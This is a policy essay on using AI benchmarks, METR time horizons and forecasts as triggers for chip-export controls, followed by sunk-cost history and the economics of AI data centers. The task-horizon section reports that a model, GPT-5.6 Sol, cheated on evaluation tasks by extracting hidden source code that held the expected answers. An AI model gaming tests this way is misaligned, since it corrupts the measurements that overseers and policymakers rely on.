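Combining many benchmarks reduces the influence of any single test, but the result then depends on how the tests are weighted. The research organization Epoch AI publishes one such index. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scores 166 overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. On software tests alone, Fable scores 167 and Astra 164. Of the two, only Astra would set off a trigger at 165 based on the overall score, and only Fable would set off one based on the software score.

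### Task horizons

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a two-hour horizon should complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, a larger share of shorter tasks and a smaller share of longer ones.

METR gives each model about 230 tasks, mostly in software, and usually lets it try each one eight times. It then fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

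*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the horizon and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is 50%. Setting *p* to 80% and solving for *t* gives a stricter horizon, *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*). With a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an invented *β* of 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours. A law would have to specify which horizon it uses, because the choice could move the trigger by a factor of ten.

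Suppose Congress had required tighter chip controls once any model's 50% horizon reached 16 hours. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Sol's measured horizon depended on how METR scored these cheating attempts.

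| Treatment of cheating | Horizon (hours) | 95% confidence interval (hours) | Would a 16-hour trigger fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 | 5 to 40 | No |
| Discard the attempt | 71 | 13 to 11,400 | Yes |
| Count as success | Over 270 | Beyond METR's reliable range | Yes |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust, but it still concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol could not fully automate AI research. So METR could answer a question that mattered for policy even though its main measurement was unreliable.

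Cheating is only one source of error. In March, METR (2026) described a mistake in its statistical model that had made the fitted curves too shallow. Correcting it lowered the estimated time horizons of recent AI models by up to 20%. An estimate of 18 hours, for example, could have fallen to 14.4. A law would need to say whether such a correction withdraws controls that have already taken effect.

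The same analysis shows how much the estimated horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's leading model at the time, depends on reasonable choices of method. The estimate was about 12 hours on all tasks but just over seven on the tasks that METR had kept private. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, the estimate fell to nine hours. It fell even though the results were strictly better, because a few surprising failures on easy tasks no longer stretched the fitted curve.

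Long tasks are the weakest part of the measure. METR's suite had no task over 30 hours, and METR (2026) acknowledged in January that it had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. That was too wide to tell whether progress had sped up or the score was due to chance.

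These errors look less serious when converted into time. If horizons double every four months, roughly the recent pace, a model with an 11.3-hour horizon is only about two months short of 16 hours, and misreading a horizon by a factor of two moves the trigger by four months. That may be acceptable for a factory subsidy, but chip sellers could ship many chips in that time. If growth slows, the same error moves the trigger by more than four months.

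METR published a new suite of tasks in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the suite, warned that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure." The new tasks are much longer and more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. Progress remained exponential on some capabilities, but the models were weaker at judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Newer models had still improved over the year, from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above" it.

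Critics doubt that the horizon describes real work at all. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR uses only tasks that a computer can score, that no task requires models to coordinate with anyone, and that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. METR acknowledges the first two limits.

Company data partly support the critics. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures from OpenAI and Google on their own employees' tasks. After adjusting for unclear assignments and faulty tools, he estimates that OpenAI's models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 times as long, or nearly nine hours. Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, and a specialist can be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold adjustment would leave the benchmark estimates more than three times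 as long as Naam's.

Naam also finds that between June and October 2026 the real-work horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend predicted. If he is right, a 16-hour trigger based on METR's tasks could fire years before AI systems can do 16 hours of ordinary research work. Such a trigger would suit a policy meant to act early, but it would be a poor test of whether a forecast had come true.

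### Forecasts

Forecasters can consider evidence that no benchmark covers, which gives forecasts one advantage over tests. But three well-known forecasts moved in different directions over roughly the same months of 2026.

| Source | What it forecasts | How the date moved | What a rule to review on movement would have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI that can do all of a leading AI company's coding | Earlier | Opened a review, with an argument for tightening |
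| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI that passes a set list of tests | Later | Opened a review, with an argument for loosening |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI better than top professionals at nearly all non-physical work | Stayed at 2050 | Nothing |

These forecasts can all be reasonable because they concern different events. The AI Futures Project is a small nonprofit that models when AI will automate AI research. Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast, and its tests for weak AGI (artificial general intelligence) include a Turing test and an old Atari game. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts, and its 2050 date applies only if such AI arrives before 2100.

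If Congress required BIS to review chip controls whenever a forecast moved by a set amount, whether a review took place would therefore depend almost entirely on which forecast Congress had named. Averaging the three forecasts would not help much, since opposite movements could cancel out and leave officials with no signal in a year when forecasters had learned a lot.

Forecasts moved again in November after METR's report on Anthropic. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, head of the AI Futures Project, saying that an "intelligence explosion" now seemed likely in 2027 "after all." Even people who share his concerns disagreed. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worried that others were overreacting.

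Such swings partly reflect how sensitive the models are to their assumptions. In the AI Futures model, changing a single assumption about how fast the growth of time horizons speeds up can move the predicted arrival of the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050. The model also uses METR's time-horizon data, so a law that relied on both a time horizon and this forecast would count much of the same evidence twice.

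### If-then commitments

In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky proposed that AI developers and governments decide in advance how to respond to particular capabilities. If a model can do X, its developer must have protections Y in place or delay the model until they are ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, its developer would first have to prevent customers from using it that way.

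People who disagree about timelines can still agree on such a commitment. Someone who expects dangerous AI in 2040 gives up little by promising to act when it arrives, and someone who expects it in 2027 gets a promise that they think will take effect soon. Congress could, for example, loosen chip controls now on condition that they tighten if a test shows a particular capability. But this only works if someone runs the test in time and the promise is still in force.

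**Anthropic's pause pledge.** Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards were not ready. The company removed this pledge in February 2026. Under the new version, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that stopping alone could put less careful companies ahead. This is reasonable, but that competition was already visible in 2023. Outsiders can place little reliance on a commitment that a company can rewrite when it becomes hard to keep.

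Anthropic kept other thresholds. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, one is reached when AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one year. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development. In August 2026, it said it did not believe its models had reached that point.

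METR's best guess in November was that the rate of progress had roughly doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. Whether this crosses the line depends on how the estimate is read. If the total rate doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.8 times its earlier level, just short of the line. thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic had probably crossed it. Naam cites two economists who found that higher spending explained much of the acceleration.

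Outsiders cannot settle whether AI progress can be measured well enough to trigger policy. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of the acceleration appeared only in models Anthropic had not released, so an official with access only to public models would have seen it later, if at all.

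Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cyber capability if it can find unknown flaws in well-defended systems and build working attacks largely by itself. The framework requires safeguards for such a model during development as well as before release. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its model Astra would reach this level, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. In September it declared that Astra had crossed the threshold, and it began releasing the model the same week. According to Business Standard, OpenAI limited the most dangerous capabilities to a small group of vetted users.

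This trigger worked better than Anthropic's pledge because OpenAI measured the capability, announced the result and changed its conduct. But OpenAI also wrote the threshold, ran the tests and judged its own safeguards. Crossing the highest level changed the terms of the release but barely delayed it. OpenAI made its largest concession later that month, when it dropped the planned release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. That decision came from a judgment about one model, not from the cyber threshold.

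### How often an alarm would be false

Even a good test can produce mostly false alarms if what it detects is rare. Suppose that, of every 1,000 models tested, 100 are dangerous enough to justify tighter chip controls. The test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 15% of the others. That produces 90 correct alarms and 135 false ones, so only 40% of the alarms are correct. Yet the test classifies 85.5% of all models correctly, which makes it more accurate than the signal in the earlier worked example.

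A law could require two tests to agree, or let either one set off the trigger. The results below assume that the tests are equally good and their errors are unrelated.

| Trigger | Dangerous models flagged (of 100) | Other models flagged (of 900) | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 90 | 135 | 40% |
| Both of two tests | 81 | 20 | 80% |
| Either of two tests | 99 | 250 | 28% |

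Requiring two signals to agree removes most of the false alarms but nearly doubles the number of dangerous models missed, from 10 to 19. In practice the gain would be smaller because the signals' errors are related. A model that cheats on one test is likely to cheat on another, and a company that withholds data from one evaluator can withhold it from the next. The best pairs combine signals that fail for different reasons, such as a task horizon and a company's records of how its staff use AI.

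### Triggers that start a review

The consequence of an alarm matters as much as the test. Suppose that tightening controls by mistake does 10 units of harm. If every alarm from the single test above tightens them automatically, the 135 false alarms do 1,350 units of harm.

Suppose instead that each alarm starts a review that costs 1, and that reviewers dismiss 80% of the false alarms. The 225 reviews cost 225 and the 27 remaining mistakes cost 270, totaling 495. If the reviewers also wrongly dismiss 10% of the correct alarms, they miss nine additional dangerous models. The review is still better unless each of those misses costs more than 95, or about ten times as much as a false alarm.

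Some supporters of chip controls would estimate the harm from a miss to be far greater than that. They could ask for a temporary freeze on new licenses during the review, which would limit the harm from delay without making the tighter rule permanent.

A review could start when the top of a measurement's confidence interval passes the threshold, and the policy could change only when the bottom does. With a threshold of 16 hours, Opus 4.6's interval of 5 to 66 hours would have started a review in early 2026. Sol's result would not have tightened the controls automatically, because its interval began below 16 hours whether METR counted cheating attempts as failures or discarded them. However, a company that opposed tighter controls would benefit from keeping the measurements imprecise, so the law would have to give evaluators enough access to narrow the interval.

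Evaluators currently depend on the companies they evaluate. METR takes no money from the major AI companies but accepts free computing credits from them, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post on Sol. METR said the review had not changed its conclusions, but warned the public not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight." Anthropic has offered six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees, but could withdraw the offer.

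A statute could provide public funding for an evaluator and give it the right to test unreleased models and publish its conclusions. Companies could fairly ask to redact technical secrets, so a government body with access to the full report could check whether the redactions hid anything important. The same body could approve any changes to the test.

A capability trigger also needs a date, because it never fires if AI develops slowly. For example, Congress could require a review if no model had passed a stated test by the end of 2029. Someone would have to keep running the test until then and publish the failures.

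## Sunk costs in race programs and AI compute construction

By the time a test or forecast shows that AI will arrive later than expected, companies and governments may have spent billions of dollars preparing for it. That money is a sunk cost. No later decision can recover it, so it should not affect whether a project continues, but experiments suggest that it often does. Race programs can also survive for other reasons, such as the low cost of finishing a nearly complete project or the influence of people who would lose out if the program ended.

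### What the experiments found

Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked students to imagine that they ran a company developing a plane that radar could not detect. A rival had just begun selling one that was faster and far more economical. One group of 48 students read that the company had invested $10 million and that the project was 90% complete, and 41 of them (85%) would spend the last 10% of the money. Another group of 60 read that the company had not started and could use its last $1 million of research funds to build such a plane. Only 10 of them (17%) would spend it.

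Past spending also seemed to make people more optimistic. When the researchers asked new groups to estimate the plane's chance of financial success, those with a project under way gave an average of 41%, compared with 34% for those without one. Officials who have paid for a race program may similarly be slow to accept a forecast that undermines it.

But the aircraft question is flawed because, as Conlon and Garland (1993) pointed out, the project that had already received more money was also closer to completion. Arkes and Blumer had tried a version in which the new plane would cost $10 million, in case students thought a $1 million plane would be inferior, and again 10 of 60 would build it. Those students, however, faced ten times the remaining cost, so neither version offered both groups the same plane for the same additional money.

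Garland and Conlon (1998) tested experienced bank managers and business students. Their willingness to invest depended strongly on how close a project was to completion, while past spending did not have the typical sunk-cost effect. Boehne and Paese (2000) also found that past spending had almost no effect. Their participants often finished nearly complete projects even when finishing was uneconomic, so being close to completion can itself lead to bad decisions.

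Later replications give mixed support for the sunk cost effect. In *Revisiting the psychology of waste*, Zhu and Feldman repeated three studies of people's wish to avoid waste, using 659 participants, and reproduced two. In *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, more people would go to a game in a snowstorm if they had paid for the ticket than if it was a gift, but most would stop playing tennis with an injured elbow despite an expensive club membership. *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money* (2023), a replication with 821 people, supported an earlier finding that time already spent has a weaker effect than money already spent.

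A well-known 1976 experiment by Barry Staw has replicated less well. He found that business students put more money into a failing choice when they felt responsible for it. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, a record of replication attempts, lists one mixed result and one failure. In the failed attempt, the 365 participants instead invested more in the more promising projects.

*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) combines results from more than 35 years of research on escalation of commitment, the tendency to persist with a failing course of action. It compares many possible causes and several theories, which helps correct the habit of blaming sunk costs for every program that is hard to stop.

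*On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) pooled 100 results to estimate the size of the effect. In decisions about whether to continue a project, past spending increased commitment by an average of 0.44 standard deviations. If answers follow a normal distribution, the average person who has already spent money is more willing to continue than about 67% of people who have not. The effect was larger after long delays between investments, which is discouraging for decade-long programs. Training in economics did not clearly reduce it, though few of the studies tested professionals or used real stakes.

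*A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects* pooled 20 experiments and found a stronger sunk cost effect in those about information technology. In eight experiments with 6,076 people, Olivola (2018) found that people also persist because of money somebody else spent. A new administration may therefore hesitate to abandon its predecessor's projects, even though it can blame the predecessor for the loss.

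### When finishing makes sense

A project can be worth finishing even if it should not have been started. Suppose a company plans to build a data-center campus for $10 billion, and a new forecast then cuts the estimated value of the finished campus to $3 billion. Whether the company should go ahead depends on when the forecast changes and how much work remains.

| Spent so far | Still to pay | Value when complete | Result of finishing from here |
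|---|---|---|---|
| $9 billion | $1 billion | $3 billion | Gain of $2 billion |
| $2 billion | $8 billion | $3 billion | Loss of $5 billion |
| $9 billion, with costs over budget | $4 billion | $3 billion | Loss of $1 billion |

The company should finish in the first row, even though the project as a whole loses $7 billion. In the last row it has spent the same amount but should stop, because finishing would cost $4 billion and the result would be worth only $3 billion.

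Resale value and cancellation fees also affect whether to finish a project. If a buyer offered $2.5 billion for the unfinished campus in the first row, the company should sell it. If stopping the project in the second row meant paying contractors $6 billion, finishing would be cheaper.

Supporters of a project often cite past spending when they could cite the remaining cost. In November 1981, two senators defended the Tennessee–Tombigbee Waterway by saying that stopping it would waste the money already invested, which one put at $1.1 billion. Congress kept funding it, and traffic on the finished waterway fell far short of the forecasts. Arkes and Blumer acknowledge that the senators may have had other motives, but the senators evidently expected the argument to persuade people.

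### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, US officials feared that the Soviets would soon have many more long-range missiles than the United States. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. In June 1961, US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers for intercontinental missiles. In September they cut the estimate to between 10 and 25, which was still too high, and expected no marked increase in the following months.

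The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. President Eisenhower's last plan had called for 540, including 90 on trains. In late 1961 Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, canceled the train-based version but planned a larger force in underground silos. The planned total later rose to at least 1,200 before McNamara settled on 1,000 in late 1964. The last missiles entered service in 1967.

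Sunk costs do not explain this well. When the estimate fell in September 1961, the Air Force had not yet put any Minuteman missiles into service, and most of the spending was still ahead.

Bargaining explains more of the Kennedy administration's missile buildup. The Air Force wanted thousands of missiles, while some of Kennedy's advisers thought about 600 would be enough. According to David Halberstam's *The Best and the Brightest*, McNamara defended 950 as the smallest number he could take to Congress without being fiercely attacked. The missile gap estimate had created expectations that lasted after it was abandoned.

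McNamara could also argue that the new estimate described Soviet forces in 1961, while the Minutemen would serve for decades. The Soviet Union built a large missile force later in the 1960s. But he said in a 1967 speech that the United States had built more than it needed because it lacked accurate information about Soviet plans, and that its buildup had affected what the Soviet Union did next. The later Soviet force is therefore weak evidence for the original forecast, because the American buildup probably helped produce it.

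The lesson for AI programs is that officials can revise a forecast early and still keep the program it inspired. The September estimate did not require anyone to recalculate the number of missiles. McNamara reviewed the force every year, but he negotiated each figure with services and legislators who were already used to a large one.

### Two programs that Congress stopped

Congress has also abandoned expensive projects. In October 1983 it canceled the Clinch River Breeder Reactor in Tennessee, and ten years later it canceled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas.

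| | Clinch River reactor | Super Collider |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Produce new nuclear fuel while generating power | Study the basic particles of matter |
| Early cost estimate | About $0.7 billion | $4.4 billion |
| Estimate near the end | About $4 billion | About $11 billion |
| Spent when Congress stopped it | About $1.7 billion | About $2 billion |
| Main supporters | The nuclear industry and Tennessee's senior senator | Physicists and the Texas delegation |

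The case for the reactor depended on a forecast from the early 1970s. US officials expected nuclear power to grow so fast that uranium would become scarce, which would make a reactor that produced its own fuel valuable. By 1983, growth in electricity demand had slowed, utilities had canceled many reactors, and uranium was cheap.

Even so, the project lasted for years after the forecast failed. President Carter tried to cancel it in 1977 because he feared the spread of nuclear weapons material, but Congress kept funding it. Howard Baker of Tennessee became Senate majority leader in 1981 and defended it with President Reagan's support. Environmental groups then joined conservatives who opposed the subsidy.

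Congress also asked the Energy Department to find more private money. Utilities had capped their contribution at roughly $250 million early on, leaving taxpayers to cover nearly all the overruns. The department's new financing plan relied on federal guarantees, so it moved little of the risk to investors. In October 1983 the Senate voted 56 to 40 against further funding. The companies that were expected to use the technology should have been willing to risk more on it if they had believed the old forecast.

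The Super Collider had broad support while states were competing to host it. After the government chose Texas in 1988, members of Congress from other states had less to gain. The project also failed to attract the foreign contributions its supporters had promised, and its cost rose while Congress was trying to reduce the deficit. In June 1993 the House saved the space station by one vote, and the next day it voted 280 to 150 against the collider. The space station had contractors in many more states than the collider, and it also had foreign partners.

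Both canceled projects needed new appropriations each year, so opponents had regular chances to stop them. Both also had more than half their cost left to spend, and contractors had dug less than 15 miles of the collider's 54-mile tunnel. With so much left to do, the economic case for finishing was weak, and judging by the completion experiments, the psychological pull to finish was probably weaker too.

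Congress provided $640 million to close the collider down, and Texas had spent hundreds of millions of dollars of its own. American physicists also lost the chance to host the discoveries that European scientists later made with a smaller machine. The cancellation shows that Congress can end a large project, but not that it was right to end this one.

### Who would bear the losses from AI construction

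Much of the money for the AI race is private, which affects who loses if timelines slip and whether anyone in government has to decide to stop.

| Commitment | Who would bear a loss first | What binds them | What could still stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate | Shareholders and lenders of the companies involved | Leases, loans and computing contracts | Later sites and later purchases |
| Large technology companies' own construction | Their shareholders | Mostly orders and leases already signed | Spending not yet under contract |
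| Data centers on federal land | Mainly the developers | Leases with the government | Sites without a signed lease |
| Power plants for data centers | The customer under contract, then other electricity users | Decisions by state regulators | Plants not yet approved |
| Government stake in Intel | Taxpayers | A share purchase already made | Further purchases |
| Chip-factory tax credit | Taxpayers, with companies sharing the cost | Federal tax law | New projects after the deadline |

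In January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in US data centers over four years. President Trump presented the plan at the White House, but the venture was private and the $500 billion was a nonbinding goal.

Leases can commit a company to AI data centers for longer than its customers have agreed to use them. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to buy $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over about five years. In December 2025 Oracle told investors that it had committed to an additional $248 billion of leases, nearly all for data centers and cloud capacity, with terms of 15 to 19 years. If a customer left after five years, Oracle would still owe at least ten years of rent on a data center leased on those terms and would have to find another tenant.

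Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest well over $600 billion between them in 2026, much of it in AI. They can change such plans without anyone's permission. In early 2025, Microsoft paused a $1 billion data-center project in Ohio and reportedly dropped several leases elsewhere. Its total spending was still growing, so these decisions suggest that a company can drop a site, but they are weaker evidence that the industry could halt construction without serious losses.

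Taxpayers could end up covering the companies' losses if the companies grew large enough to threaten the wider economy. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might guarantee some of the borrowing for AI chips. She soon withdrew the remark, and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it did not want guarantees for its data centers. David Sacks also ruled out a federal bailout. These statements would not bind a later government in a financial crisis.

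In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centers and to offer federal land for them. The Energy Department chose four of its own sites, including one at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. It expected private developers to pay for construction, so taxpayers would risk little beyond losing other uses of the land.

Electricity customers pay more when old power plants are kept running. In May 2025 the US Department of Energy ordered a Michigan coal plant, J.H. Campbell, to stay open days before it was due to close, and customers across the region share the cost. Growing demand from data centers is part of the department's general argument for keeping old plants open. Federal law limits such emergency orders to 90 days, but the department has repeatedly renewed this one. The emergency powers behind export controls have also outlasted their short expiry dates.

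In August 2025 the US government agreed to take a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, using money it had already awarded to the company but not yet paid. Under the original subsidy agreement, the government paid Intel as the company met construction milestones. The new deal dropped those milestones, along with the government's rights to take back the earlier payments or share in certain gains from them.

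Taxpayers can now profit if Intel's shares rise, which an ordinary grant would not allow. But officials gave up a way to withhold money if the factories fell behind or demand did not appear. The government can sell its shares, though a large sale could lower their price. An official who wants the investment to look successful may also be reluctant to impose tougher policies on Intel.

### The tax credit for chip factories

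The CHIPS Act of 2022 also created a tax credit for companies that build chip factories in the United States. It originally covered 25% of the cost of qualifying buildings and equipment. The tax law of July 2025 raised the rate to 35% for property that enters service after 2025. Construction must still begin by December 31, 2026, unless Congress extends the credit. Members of both parties had proposed a longer period.

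Companies must start a project by the deadline, but they generally have up to ten years to complete it. Under Treasury Department rules, a company can show it has started by doing significant physical work or by spending at least 5% of the project's cost. A company building a $20 billion factory that qualifies in full could spend $1 billion in December 2026 and later receive a $7 billion credit, even if AI timelines had lengthened in the meantime.

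A deadline of this kind rewards companies for starting early. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear executive who described a similar strategy in 1981. He said the industry's trick was to get plants under construction before opponents could organize, because nobody would stop once enough steel and concrete were in the ground. The deadline can have the same effect even if a chip company doesn't intend it.

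Congress could repeal the credit for factories already under construction, but that would hurt companies that had invested relying on it, and investors would trust the next subsidy less. If Congress wants the option to stop, writing it into the law from the start is easier. For example, Congress could pay the full rate only on spending in the first four years and require a new decision before subsidizing the rest.

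Part of the case for the credit does not depend on AI timelines, because a disruption in Taiwan would leave the US military and many ordinary industries short of chips.

### How long the assets last

The parts of an AI data center wear out or become obsolete at very different rates.

| Asset | Approximate useful life | Use if very capable AI comes late |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips and servers | Often five or six years in company accounts | Ordinary AI services until better chips replace them |
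| Data-center building | 20 years or more | New generations of servers |
| Chip factory | Decades for the building, less for many of its tools | Chips for other products, sometimes after new investment |
| Gas power plant | 30 years or more | Electricity for other customers |

Chips limit lock-in because they age quickly. If a company replaces a fifth of its chips each year and then stops buying, its oldest chips are due for retirement almost immediately, and all of them reach the end of their accounting life within five years. Some investors think the useful life is even shorter. In 2025, Amazon cut its estimate of some servers' useful life from six years to five, citing faster technological change, especially in AI.

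The short service life of chips also makes early purchases wasteful if a race is the only reason for them. A chip bought in 2026 may contribute to a breakthrough in 2028, but it will probably have left service years before a breakthrough in 2036.

Meta's Louisiana campus combines several of these lifetimes. In October 2025 Meta announced that funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl would own 80% of the $27 billion project. Meta's leases initially run for only four years. If it leaves during the first 16 years of operation, it may have to compensate the owners, up to a limit, for a fall in the property's value. The local utility is building three gas plants to supply the campus under a 15-year contract with Meta.

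If the gas plants last 30 years and customers repay their cost evenly, half of that cost will still be unpaid when Meta's contract ends. Other customers may then have to pay it, unless Meta renews or the region needs the power anyway. Meta can reconsider its data center long before those customers can stop paying for the plants.

### Whether the computing power will be useful anyway

Supporters of rapid construction can answer that computing power has many uses even if very capable AI is decades away. Companies already use AI for programming, customer service and research. Data centers can serve other kinds of computing, and new power plants can supply homes and factories. On this view, a bad forecast delays full use of the capacity by a few years.

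That is a good answer for power lines, buildings and chips that companies would have bought anyway. Telephone companies laid far too much fiber-optic cable in the late 1990s, and many of them failed, but society still benefited because the cable carried internet traffic for years afterward. AI chips are a less reassuring case because, unlike cable, they can't sit unused for many years and still be useful.

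Useful capacity can also cost too much. Suppose a data center costs $10 billion and would earn $8 billion from ordinary uses. These earnings reduce the potential loss, but the owner needs another $2 billion in value from an early breakthrough to break even. If the owner could wait three years and build equivalent capacity for $6 billion, the benefits of racing would have to justify paying $4 billion more to build early.

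Private investors can make that judgment with their own money. Governments have a harder time justifying subsidies for the same capacity, because investors would have paid for some of it anyway. The subsidy should pay only for benefits a company cannot capture, such as greater security of supply. If officials count all the commercial uses of a data center as a benefit of their program, they will overstate what the public money achieved.

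### Staged funding, exit payments and review points

Staged funding leaves more of the money unspent when evidence about the forecast arrives. In an invented example, a government can commit 100 to a computing program at once, or spend 20 on a first stage and the other 80 after it learns whether a forecast was right. The forecast has a 50% chance of being right. The finished program is worth 180 if the forecast is right and 40 if it is wrong.

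| Funding | Result if the forecast is right | Result if it is wrong | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 80 | −60 | 10 |
| Two stages | 80 | −20 | 30 |
| Two stages, with an exit payment of 15 | 80 | −35 | 22.5 |
| Two stages, with an exit payment of 50 | 80 | −60 | 10 |

In the last row, stopping would cost an exit payment of 50 on top of the 20 already spent, so the government finishes a program it no longer wants. Any exit payment above 40 has this effect. A smaller one can still be worthwhile, because contractors may refuse to build a first stage unless they have some protection in case the government stops.

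Staging gains less if the compute would still be useful under long timelines. If the program were worth 90 even when the forecast was wrong, the government would pay the remaining 80 whether or not the forecast was right, and staging would gain nothing. Staging is most valuable for the parts of a program that have few other uses.

Supporters of a race will object that staging causes delay. In this example, staging is still better unless the delay reduces the program's value by more than 40 when the forecast is right. A six-month pause could plausibly do that if the breakthrough is expected within two years. Officials could shorten the delay by preparing land, permits and power connections during the first stage and ordering the chips later, since they lose value fastest.

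Electricity regulators have begun to require exit payments from companies, to protect the public if those companies leave. In July 2025 Ohio's regulator approved rules for large new data centers served by the utility AEP Ohio. The data centers must pay for at least 85% of the power they say they need, even if they use less, for up to 12 years, and they owe a fee if they cancel. AEP Ohio later reported that requests for new data-center connections had fallen from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Many of the withdrawn requests were probably speculative, so the rules also gave the utility a better forecast of demand before it built anything.

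Public programs could include similar terms. A company that receives subsidized power or land could pay a deposit to cover what the public would lose if the company left. The deposit should shrink as other customers take up the capacity. Otherwise, it would discourage the company from closing a data center that nobody needs.

A review between stages should cover the remaining cost, the value of the finished project and the cost of stopping. In *When it comes to decisions, breaking up is hard to do*, Sleesman advises setting specific goals before the investment begins and consulting a neutral third party later. He also recommends comparing the project with another use of the money instead of asking only whether to continue or quit. For a public computing program, the alternative might be renting capacity from a private company for two years.

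These reviews need to happen while most of the money is unspent. At 90% completion, even a badly conceived project may be cheap to finish, so honest reviewers will often approve it. Legislators also have to keep control of the next payment. Congress could refuse another year of funding for Clinch River, but it has no comparable yearly vote on a tax credit for a factory that has already qualified.
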